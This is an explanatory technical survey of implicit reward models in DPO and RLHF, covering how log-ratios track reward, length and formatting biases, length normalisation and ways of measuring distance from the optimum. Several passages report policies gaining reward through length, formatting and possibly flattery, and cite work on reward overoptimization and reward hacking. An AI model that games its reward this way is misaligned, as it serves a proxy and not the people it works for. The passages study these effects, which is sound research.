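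In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated what causes the gap. They trained both kinds of reward model from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. They distinguished two kinds of unfamiliar data. In a token-level shift, the content is similar but the wording differs, for example because GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. In a domain shift, the subject changes, for example from general chat to mathematics or code.

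| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did poorly when the wording changed but quite well when the subject changed. After training on UltraFeedback, it beat the explicit model by ten points on domain shifts, which Razin and colleagues do not explain, and trailed it by ten points on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback itself. That deficit fits poorly with the near-tie that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data, though the two teams used different models and settings. Razin and colleagues suggest that held-out chat responses resemble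 a mild token-level shift, because they share meaning with the training responses but not their exact words.

### Why wording matters so much

An explicit reward model scores a response by applying one list of weights to the feature vector of the complete response. If training changes only those weights, an update raises the score of a new response when its feature vector is more similar to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. The response's tokens affect the score only through that vector, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar feature vectors.

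For an implicit reward, Razin and colleagues derive a more complicated rule, assuming that only the output layer changes. The update to a new response is a sum over every pairing of its tokens with the tokens of the training responses. Each term is the inner product of the two feature vectors multiplied by a coefficient. For a token a in the new response and a token b in the preferred training response, the coefficient is

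[1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0] − (probability of a where b occurred) − (probability of b where a occurred) + (overlap of the two next-token distributions).

Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and one other token 0.1. The overlap is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the training response used "yes", the coefficient for "yes" in the new response is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, and the coefficient for "sure" is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. This part of the update therefore lowers the reading of "sure", even though it is a near-synonym, because the two tokens are alternatives at the same position, and it lowers more probable alternatives by a larger amount.

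In the special case where responses have one token and the feature vectors stay fixed, a DPO step changes only the output vectors of the two tokens in the training pair. Any two tokens that never appeared in training therefore keep equal log-ratios, so the implicit reward ties on every such pair and its accuracy is exactly 50%. An explicit reward model in the same setting can still rank unseen tokens correctly if their feature vectors are well organised.

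In a controlled experiment, implicit rewards did even worse than 50% on paraphrases. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained four small models to prefer agreement. Explicit and implicit rewards both reached 100% on the original wording, including for new statements. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit rewards scored about 2%, meaning they ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order.

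Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can learn to recognise good answers without learning to generate them. This counts against the best known of the rival explanations they tested, which is that an implicit reward has to learn to generate good answers, a harder task than recognising them. The log-ratio can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ while leaving the total probability of right answers at most exp(δ/β) times its original value, which may still be negligible. They also trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the explicit model, although its policy could not produce a single correct cycle.

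Two smaller differences remained. An implicit reward uses the feature vectors of intermediate tokens as well as the last one, and it subtracts the reference's log-probability. The researchers trained explicit models on the intermediate vectors and implicit rewards without a reference, and neither change accounted for the gap. Wording is therefore the best-supported explanation, though the theory behind it holds the feature vectors fixed, and real training changes them. (Length and formatting are also features of the surface of a text, and they are the subject of the next section.)

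Results from recently released models are loosely consistent with this. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the log-ratio of the DPO-trained Tulu-3-8B averages 55.4, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a leading explicit reward model of similar size, averages 70.0. The two models learned from different data, so the difference may have little to do with whether the reward is a log-ratio or an explicit model.

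### Accuracy against the size of the gaps

Doubling every reading or compressing the large gaps would not change accuracy, so testing whether readings match the reward requires labels that show how strongly one response is preferred. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) used UltraFeedback, in which language-model judges give each response a numerical score. They compared the score gap in each test pair with the gap in readings for several versions of DPO on Llama-3.2-3B.

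Two of these versions used extra labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. One represented every preference equally in those labels, and the other included strong preferences more often. The equal version was the most accurate of all the versions, about eight percentage points ahead of the nearest baseline. But its linear correlation with the true score gaps was much lower than the other's, even though the two ordered the gaps about equally well. It partly traded accuracy on pairs with large differences for accuracy on close pairs. Choosing between these two models by accuracy would therefore favor the one whose readings were less proportional to the scores.

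### Useful scores for single steps

The best case for log-ratios trained on limited labels comes from mathematics. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training one normally requires a label for every step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, instead trained a log-ratio on whole solutions, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. They scored each step by its share of the log-ratio and called the result an implicit process reward model.

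To justify this, they prove that the reading summed up to any point in a solution equals

β log E[ exp(implicit reward of the whole solution / β) ],

where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy might finish the solution. The sum is therefore a forecast of the final reading, and lies between the average and the best that the reference could achieve from there. However, every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the identity holds for any pair of language models, trained or not, provided that the reference can write whatever the other model can. Whether the step scores track correctness is a separate, empirical matter.

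In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, choosing solutions by log-ratio gave more correct answers than using a process reward model that needed at least 38 times as much computation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then wrote sets of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Yuan and colleagues scored the steps by log-ratio and chose the solution from each set whose weakest step scored highest. With DPO as the training loss, the chosen solutions were right 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for the process reward model, which was trained on automatically generated step labels. A simpler loss, which needs only a right-or-wrong label for each solution and no pairs, gave 48.4%.

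Much of this success did not come from the log-ratio. The three models averaged 39.1% when they wrote a single solution. Choosing solutions by the step probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without DPO training or a reference model, raised this to 45.8%. DPO training added the remaining 4.6 points, and leaving out the reference when scoring lowered accuracy little or not at all. The scores are useful for choosing solutions, but they are weaker evidence that the difference between the two models contains the reward.

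Yuan and colleagues also had the trained models solve problems directly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the test problems before training. The DPO version, which was the best at choosing solutions, solved 25.8%. The version trained with KTO, another loss, was the worst of the four at choosing solutions but the only one that improved at solving problems, to 46.6%.

If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the success rate at the KL-regularised optimum is at least as high as the reference's. The DPO policy's success rate on the test problems was lower, so the policy was far from that optimum, and on some problems its log-ratio must be higher for a wrong continuation than for a right one. The log-ratio could still rank the three models' solutions well, perhaps because they seldom contained the mistakes that training had made more likely.

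## Why do length and formatting take up so much of the log-ratio?

A response's log-ratio can depend heavily on features that have little to do with its content, such as length, lists and bold text. This is partly because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so small shifts add up in long responses. Training can also change length and formatting easily, so they may change before anything else does. And the reward itself may be higher for longer or more formatted responses, in which case the log-ratio should reflect that. Most published measurements concern length, and few can be used to distinguish these causes.

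### Small shifts add up over tokens

If training has raised the log-probability of each token by an average of 0.02, a 300-token answer's log-ratio is 4 higher than a 100-token answer's. At β = 0.1, this adds 0.4 to the reading, which is twice the gap between A and B in the running example, even if the two answers are equally good. This can't happen at the KL-regularised optimum under a reward that ignores length, because answers with equal rewards have equal total log-ratios there, so the longer answer has a smaller average log-ratio per token.

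Whether the log-ratio tends to rise or fall with length depends on which model generated the text. If the tuned policy did, the expected log-ratio of each next token is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at that point, which is never negative, so the total tends to rise. If the reference did, the expected value is minus a KL divergence, so the total tends to fall. This happens whatever made the two models differ, even if the only difference is random noise added to the weights.

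This complicates the best-known measurement, from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), which trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and regressed its implicit reward on response length. Length explained little or nothing of the variance in reward on the dataset's labelled responses, but 30–46% on the policy's own answers. Park and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates a preference for length beyond its training data. But they found the same bias in runs whose objective penalised length, where the log-ratio ought to favour shorter answers. It did favour them on the labelled responses when the penalty was strong. The bias on the policy's own answers therefore looks at least partly like drift, which a length penalty would not remove.

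The drift can be concentrated at a small share of token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares base and tuned models token by token using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. In the tuned models' answers to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO and more than 98% for one called SimpleRL. Lowering DAPO's upper clipping limit from 0.28 to 0.2 made the changes even sparser.

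Sparse changes still add up. If 2% of tokens have an average log-ratio of 1 and the rest have a log-ratio of 0, the average is again 0.02 per token. Small shifts can also add up when the divergence is close to zero. Moving every token's probability up or down by 2% gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only about 0.00005. Such shifts could add nearly 4 to the log-ratio over 200 tokens of someone else's text, if that text happens to use mostly the tokens whose probability went up.

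DPO has this problem during training too, because its loss compares two totals over different numbers of tokens. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect with two sets of about 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. Tulu2-13B averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks before DPO, 51.0 after DPO on the first set, and 40.6 after DPO on the second.

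Labels that always favour the shorter answer might do damage by themselves. But a version of DPO that compares equal numbers of tokens scored 49.7 on the same set, so the unequal totals seem to have caused most of the drop. (The score equals the starting one, so this version may simply have changed the model less.)

### Length can change before content does

A model ends its answer by producing a special end token, so a change to one logit can alter the length of every answer. Suppose a model stops with probability 1% at each token, which gives answers that average about 100 tokens. Lowering the end token's logit by 0.7 everywhere halves that probability and doubles the average length. Each extra token adds 0.005 to the log-ratio, so a 300-token answer has a log-ratio about 1.0 higher than a 100-token answer, even though the model's choice of words hasn't changed.

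Training also affects length more consistently than content. Suppose a log-linear policy is trained on 1,000 equally common prompts, with one length weight shared by all prompts and a separate weight for the content of each prompt's answers. The features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the reward weights are 1.0 for content and 0.1 for length. Ordinary gradient ascent updates the length weight on every prompt but each content weight on only one prompt in 1,000.

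| Training time t (β = 0.1) | Weight of length in the reading | Weight of content in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.003 |
| 1,054 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimum | 0.100 | 1.000 |

Until about t = 1,054, the log-ratio makes length look more important than content, although the reward gives length only a tenth of the weight it gives content. This is an extreme case, because in practice what a model learns about content on one prompt also carries over to others. The distortion comes from using ordinary gradients. An ideal natural-gradient update would move both kinds of weight toward their final values at the same rate.

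The kernel analysis of shared weights supports the same conclusion. Tomihari found that a model's output layer approaches its final weights sooner than the rest of the network. Because changes to that layer carry over between contexts, end tokens and formatting marks should be easy to adjust, though Tomihari measured neither. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) proves that how fast the weights change under DPO depends on how distinguishable the preferences are.

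Park and colleagues found that on HH, a dataset of assistant dialogues, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first 10% of an epoch (one pass through the data). The labels explain little of this increase, since preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked then, and further training only raised length and KL divergence. With a length penalty, answers hardly lengthened at first and the win rate rose steadily over two epochs. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so the early peak may partly reflect that bias.

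In a follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) regressed the log-ratio on length for DPO models of three sizes at several checkpoints. Length explained more of the variance in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, and more when the policy's KL divergence from the reference was small. They suggest that models with limited capacity or a limited KL budget rely more on simple features. If so, an unfinished policy's log-ratio should give too much weight to length mostly early in training. The drift over tokens could also contribute to these results, because the regressions again used the models' own samples.

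DPO doesn't always make answers longer. Lu and colleagues found that it lengthened Tulu2-13B's answers from 262 tokens to 372 but left Llama3-8B-Instruct's at about 420. They attribute this to the Llama model's earlier training, which already included RLHF and DPO. When an earlier stage has already changed an easy feature such as length, the reference model includes that change, so the feature may hardly appear in the next stage's log-ratio.

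### Some rewards do favour length and formatting

In early RLHF, the rewards themselves rose with length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. To see how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped outputs from before and after training by length, in 20-token bins, and measured the gain within each bin.

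| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain within length bins | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (web questions) | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 0.67 |

The correlations are averages over sets of eight responses to the same prompt. The 2.0% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. A run with three times the KL penalty gave 15.1%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

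PPO with length as its only reward did about as well as PPO with the learned reward. Its win rates against the starting model were 56% on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63%. (Language models judged these comparisons and may have favoured length themselves.)

The labels favoured length much less strongly than the reward models did. The longer response won 55.7% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. The reward models had therefore given an easily learned feature more weight than the labels justified. A large length effect in the log-ratio could accurately reflect the training reward while overstating how much people preferred longer responses.

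Recent studies still find such biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five style biases, including length and bold text. From a sample of 50 pairs, *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies six likely biases of one reward model, including redundant elaboration and polished language.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) measured this effect on RM-Bench, where style favours the right answer in easy pairs and the wrong answer in hard pairs. An uncorrected reward model scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 42.0% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. In a single run, a correction based only on length reversed the bias, with scores of 46.3% on the easy pairs and 72.0% on the hard ones. The correction also lowered the average score on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, from 74.0% to 64.6%.

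According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting a reward model for length tends to redirect training toward other features that correlate with quality, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. A log-ratio that no longer varies with length may therefore still reflect other surface features.

### A test that separates the path from the reward

Anyone who has the training reward can check whether the log-ratio exaggerates length. The first step is to collect several responses to each prompt and compute the log-ratio, the training reward and features such as token count, number of bold phrases and whether the answer is correct for each one. Subtracting the average for each prompt then removes the unknown constant. The last step is to regress both the log-ratio and the reward on the features and compare the weights.

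If the policy is an exponential tilt by the reward, every weight in the log-ratio regression is exactly λ times the corresponding weight in the reward regression. This is true even if the list leaves out features that correlate with length, because the omission affects both regressions equally. The test also doesn't require knowing β or how long training ran, because λ can be any value that is the same for every feature. Suppose the results are as follows.

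| Feature | Weight in the reward | Weight in the log-ratio | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| One more bold phrase | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |
| One more token | 0.001 | 0.020 | 20 |

Correctness and bold text both give a tilt strength of 4, so the log-ratio accurately reflects the reward for bold text. At that strength, each token should add only 0.004 to the log-ratio. When one answer is 200 tokens longer than another, length adds 4.0 to its log-ratio. The reward accounts for 0.8 of this, and the other 3.2 comes from the path of training.

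The log-ratio drifts upward over text from the tuned policy and downward over text from the reference, so the test's result depends on which responses are used. One could run the test on both kinds of text and on a third source, but rewritten answers would give tighter control. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on school arithmetic, using concise correct answers and verbose versions that average 477 words. Scoring the same pairs by log-ratio would separate the effect of verbosity from that of correctness, although rewriting also changes the wording, and implicit rewards are sensitive to wording.

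Ordinary accuracy tests can't replace this comparison, because the benchmarks also contain surface cues. *UNMASK* (2026) finds that length and formatting are the main signs of a rejected response in one part of RewardBench 2. A log-ratio could do well there just by giving short, plain text higher scores. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a harder test from human votes, using only pairs in which the rejected response is at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and has at least as much formatting.

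Researchers have published the two halves of the regression test separately. Singhal and colleagues measured how the reward varied with length, but not how the log-ratio did. Park and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratio on length, but DPO has no separate reward model to compare it with. Squaring the correlations in Singhal and colleagues' *A Long Way to Go* suggests that length explained roughly 30–52% of the variance in reward among answers to the same prompt. Park and colleagues' figure for the log-ratio was 30–46%. The models, data and methods all differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, these figures give no reason to think that the log-ratio exaggerates length compared with the reward models of that time. Shares of variance also can't show whether it does, because noise lowers them without changing the weights.

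### Dividing by length

The usual way to correct for summing over tokens is length normalisation, which divides the log-ratio by the number of tokens. If the drift is even, this completely removes its effect on comparisons between responses, because a shift of 0.02 per token adds 0.02 to every response's average, whatever its length. But the exact link to the reward holds for the total log-ratio, not the average.

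Take two answers to the same prompt from a policy that has reached the optimum, and suppose β log Z is 0.8.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Reading | Reading per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 300 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| Short | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

Only the totals rank the answers correctly. The unknown constant β log Z cancels when we compare totals, but averaging divides it by a different length for each answer. If β log Z were 1.2, the readings would be −0.2 and −0.3, the averages would be −0.067 and −0.300, and the long answer would have the higher average by a wide margin. So the order of the averages depends on a constant that nobody can compute from the two models.

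Dividing the log-ratio by the response's length is correct if the training loss also used the average. With enough data and a flexible policy, a DPO loss that compares average log-ratios makes β times the average equal to the reward plus a constant for the prompt. The total is then misleading, because it multiplies the reward by the length. To choose between the total and the average, a reader therefore has to know which loss the developers used.

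Some losses give no simple formula for adjusting the log-ratio. Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one has, then compares the two sums of token log-ratios. On average, this multiplies the longer response's log-ratio by the shorter length divided by the longer, so the adjustment changes with each pair. For the two answers above, it would reduce the long answer's reading from 0.2 to 0.067 and leave the short one's at 0.1, again putting them in the wrong order. SimPO uses average log-probabilities without a reference model, so it doesn't fit a log-ratio.

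These methods can still produce better models, though none of the results below shows that the adjusted log-ratio is closer to the reward. On HH, Lu and colleagues report that SamPO beat the starting model in 82.8% of comparisons with answers averaging 113 tokens, while DPO won 74.5% with answers averaging 250. SimPO won 78.9%, but its answers averaged 15 tokens and often left out necessary content. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO computes likelihoods and reports better performance with outputs 10–40% shorter.

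Park and colleagues' penalty reduces length without breaking the link. They subtract α times the number of tokens from the reward in the training objective, so the optimum becomes an exponential tilt by the reduced reward. The original reward is then

r(x, y) = β × log-ratio + β log Z(x) + α × number of tokens.

Adding α per token to the reward read from the log-ratio recovers the original reward, up to the usual constant. With α = 0.01, one of the values used on HH, the correction changes the gap between two answers by 2.0 if their lengths differ by 200 tokens. Someone who didn't know about the penalty would wrongly conclude that the labellers strongly preferred short answers.

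## How can the distance from the optimum be measured?

Someone who has both models, β and the training reward can measure how far a policy is from the optimum. One measure is how close the training objective is to its maximum, but the reward read from the log-ratio can still have large errors when the objective is nearly there. Comparing the training reward with the log-ratio for each response reveals more of these errors.

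### The shortfall in the objective

As shown in the first section, a policy's objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), so it is β KL(π‖π*) below its maximum. Since the reading error is β log(π/π*), this gap is also the average reading error over responses sampled from the policy. Tan and Hong derive the same identity averaged over prompts.

In the running example, the ideal run that stopped at t = 5 had nearly reached the optimal value of its objective, but the reward read from it recovered only 39% of each reward gap. The table shows how the average hides the errors.

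| Response | Probability | Reading error | Probability × error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.152 | −0.092 | −0.014 |
| B | 0.828 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| C | 0.021 | 0.514 | 0.011 |

The last column adds up to 0.021, the difference between the policy's objective of 0.776 and the attainable 0.797. C has by far the largest error, but the policy produces C only 2% of the time, and A's negative error cancels part of the rest.

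Near the optimum, the shortfall is roughly the variance of the reading error divided by 2β, so making the errors ten times smaller makes the shortfall about a hundred times smaller. When the ideal run has recovered 90% of each reward gap, the shortfall is 0.0005, out of a total possible gain of 0.267. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) uses the same relationship to choose which pairs of responses people should label for DPO. It bounds the policy's shortfall by a quadratic function of the error in the policy's parameters.

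The objective also falls very little when a policy loses a good response. A policy that never wrote A but otherwise matched the optimum would score 0.048 below the optimum, although its reading for A would be minus infinity. If the optimum gave A a probability of 1% instead of 38%, the shortfall would be 0.001.

### Subtracting the reading from the reward

At the optimum, the reward minus the reading equals β log Z for every response to a prompt. Any spread in this difference across those responses is reading error, and measuring the spread doesn't require knowing log Z.

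In the stopped run, the difference is 0.889 for A, 0.768 for B and 0.283 for C, whereas at the optimum all three would be 0.797. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the differences have a mean of 0.776, which equals the objective, and a standard deviation of 0.084. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.138. The ratio of the two standard deviations, 61%, is the share of the reward that is missing from the reading. This ratio is the same for any choice of responses in an ideal run, but it depends on the choice in other runs, so it's worth computing on text from more than one source.

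Some training methods minimise this spread directly. A*-PO (*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, 2025) first estimates β log Z for each prompt, then uses least squares to fit the reading to the reward minus that estimate. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) shows that a wider family of objectives amounts to the same regression with the reward centred differently. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) fits differences between pairs of responses, so β log Z cancels.

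For a model trained this way, the final loss measures the squared reading error on the training responses, but it can mislead in two ways. An error in the estimate of log Z raises the loss without distorting any reward gap. Also, some methods measure the log-ratio relative to a recent copy of the policy, as *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) does, so a small loss shows only that the latest round came close to that round's target.

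### Slope and scatter

Plotting log-ratio against reward for one prompt separates errors of scale from errors of order. At the optimum, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/β, which is 10 in the running example. The stopped ideal run also gives a straight line, but its slope is 3.93. Scatter around the line shows that the log-ratio depends on something other than the reward, such as how common each response was before training. Combining prompts requires first subtracting each prompt's average log-ratio and average reward.

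So a wrong slope usually comes from the scale, and scatter from the path of training. But a path error that grows with the reward changes the slope and leaves no scatter. A finished run can also deviate from the line if the program used a KL estimator with a different optimum. For example, the estimator that pulls toward KL(π_ref‖π) gives log-ratios that depend only on the reward but follow a curve.

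A high correlation is weak evidence that the order is right. One policy in the first section gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04. A line fitted to its three points has a slope of 2.6 and explains 93% of the variance in the log-ratio, although the policy wrongly ranks B above A. C is so much worse than the others that it dominates the fit. Without C, the slope is −1.1. A set of ten samples from this policy would leave out C about two times in three, so two researchers testing the same model could easily reach opposite conclusions.

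### Estimating log Z

Computing the shortfall itself requires log Z. The direct method is to draw responses from the reference policy, average exp(reward/β) over them, and multiply the logarithm of that average by β. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* points out that the result approaches the best reward in the sample when β is very small and the average reward when β is very large.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* acknowledges that the estimate is biased because the logarithm isn't linear. The estimate is too low on average, so it tends to make a policy look closer to the optimum than it is.

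Rare responses with high rewards cause a larger problem. In the running example, response A supplies 38% of Z, but the reference generates it only 5% of the time, so ten samples have a 60% chance of missing it. Drawing six Bs and four Cs would give an estimate of 0.749 for β log Z, which is below the 0.776 that the stopped policy has reached. Drawing one A, six Bs and three Cs would give 0.829. Both estimates are off by more than the shortfall of 0.021 that we wanted to measure.

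With a right-or-wrong checker, the estimate can fail completely. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and β is 0.1. A hundred attempts will probably all fail, so the estimate will be zero. The true value is 0.314, and the optimal policy would solve the problem 96% of the time. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* notes that the estimate converges if the sampling policy has any chance of solving the prompt, but this may take far more samples than anyone draws.

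Sampling from the tuned policy can help estimate Z. Because the responses no longer come from the reference, each must be weighted by π_ref/π, and the quantity to average becomes exp((reward − reading)/β). At the optimum this is the same for every response, so a single sample would give Z exactly. In the stopped run, the policy writes A 15% of the time, so ten samples would all miss it only 19% of the time. But if training has made A very rare, sampling from the tuned policy works worse than sampling from the reference.

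### Bounds from both sides

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) developed a way to assess the accuracy of an estimate of log Z. Their method extends many partial responses one token at a time. A learned function, called a twist, predicts how well each one will score if the reference model finishes it. The method copies promising responses, drops unpromising ones, and tracks the weights needed to correct for this selection.

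The resulting estimate of Z is right on average even if the forecasts are poor. Its logarithm is too low on average, which gives a lower bound on log Z. For an upper bound, the program places one exact sample from π* among the partial responses and never drops it. If the two bounds are close, they give a good estimate of log Z, from which the KL divergence between the policy and π* can be estimated in both directions.

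The two directions of the KL divergence detect different errors. KL(π‖π*) averages over the responses that the policy π writes, and KL(π*‖π) averages over those that the optimum π* would write. If the policy drops a good response, KL(π‖π*) can be small, but KL(π*‖π) will be large.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to small models on three tasks. The first used a 33-million-parameter story model, with a target distribution that favoured toxic stories. The second used GPT-2 Medium, with a target that favoured one-star reviews. In the third, the story model generated 15 tokens to fit before a given continuation. They compared PPO with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimises KL(π*‖π).

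| Task | PPO, KL(π‖π*) | PPO, KL(π*‖π) | DPG, KL(π‖π*) | DPG, KL(π*‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| One-star reviews | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Filling in text | 19.37 | 14.07 | 13.27 | 4.90 |

None of the PPO policies reached its optimum. On the toxic stories, the reward is in effect the logarithm of a classifier's probability and β is 1, so PPO's shortfall of 0.98 lowers the objective as much as dividing that probability by 2.7 for every story would. PPO did better there than DPG on the direction of the KL divergence that PPO minimises and worse on the other direction, which suggests that PPO missed some of the target's responses. The comparison is less clear for reviews, where the PPO figures are uncertain by 0.31 and 0.20.

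These are direct measurements of distance from the optimum on trained networks, but the models are tiny and the texts short. The upper bound also requires an exact sample from π*, which one can obtain by drawing responses from the reference and accepting each with a probability proportional to exp(reward/β). This accepts 13% of draws in the running example, but Zhao and colleagues could need hundreds of thousands of draws in a version of the toxicity task with a strict threshold. For a large model with a small β, an exact sample may be infeasible to obtain.

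### Right-or-wrong rewards

If the reward is 0 or 1 and training follows the ideal path, a few accuracy figures are enough. An exponential tilt multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by one factor and those of all incorrect responses by another. The proportions within each group stay as they were in the reference, so the policy and the optimum differ only in accuracy. Writing p for the current accuracy on a prompt and p* for the accuracy at the optimum,

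KL(π‖π*) = p log(p/p*) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − p*)].

This is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and p*. Tan and Hong prove the result for KL(π*‖π), and the same reasoning applies to KL(π‖π*), which determines the shortfall. The target accuracy p* can be calculated from the starting accuracy, because the odds of a correct answer at the optimum are exp(1/β) times the starting odds.

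Suppose a model starts with a 20% chance of answering a prompt correctly, β is 0.1, and training stops when that chance reaches 95%. The optimum is 99.98%, so the remaining KL divergence is 0.23 and the objective is 0.023 below its maximum. Training has achieved 96% of the possible gain in the objective. But the tilt strength is the change in log-odds, 4.33, so the reading recovers only 43% of the reward gap between right and wrong answers.

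When the policy is off the ideal path, the coin-flip figure is only a lower bound on its divergence from the optimum. The full figure also includes the divergence between the policy and the reference among correct answers and among incorrect ones, each weighted by how often the policy gives such answers. Suppose A and B are correct, C is wrong, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.93 and 0.05. With β = 0.1, the full divergence is 0.361 and the coin-flip figure is 0.332. The difference is only 0.029, but B's log-ratio is 1.35 higher than A's when the two should be equal.

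The calculation also has to be done prompt by prompt. Tan and Hong note that the average divergence over prompts is at least as large as the divergence between average accuracies, so using a benchmark's overall score can make a policy look closer to the optimum than it is.

### Reward gained per unit of KL

At a given KL divergence from the reference, no policy can earn more training reward than an exponential tilt. If a policy earns less than the tilt, its log-ratio contains errors other than scale. This comparison can't detect ideal early stopping, because the stopped policy is itself a tilt and earns the maximum reward possible at its KL divergence.

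The test isn't very sensitive to ranking errors either. The policy with probabilities 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04 ranks A and B in the wrong order. It has a KL divergence of 0.289 and earns 0.780, while the ideal tilt at that divergence earns 0.788. The difference of 0.008 would be easy to miss.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives that the KL divergence of a tilt equals λ times its average reward, minus the logarithm of its normalising constant. Estimating this constant again raises the problem of rare responses, so researchers often compare against best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the running example, best-of-4 earns 0.825 at a KL divergence of 0.425, within 0.001 of the ideal tilt. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n approaches the best trade-off in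 a simplified setting. The 2025 paper finds numerically that Best-of-Poisson, a variant with a random number of draws, needs almost the same KL divergence as the tilt to earn the same reward.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes as an upper bound. In the running example, the formula gives 0.636 for best-of-4, but the true value is 0.425 because there are only three responses and samples often repeat. Treating the bound as exact makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is, which makes the trained policy look better by comparison.

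In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained GPT-3-style models with PPO and found that it led to a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the KL divergence without increasing the reward. Such changes add error to a reward read from the log-ratio.

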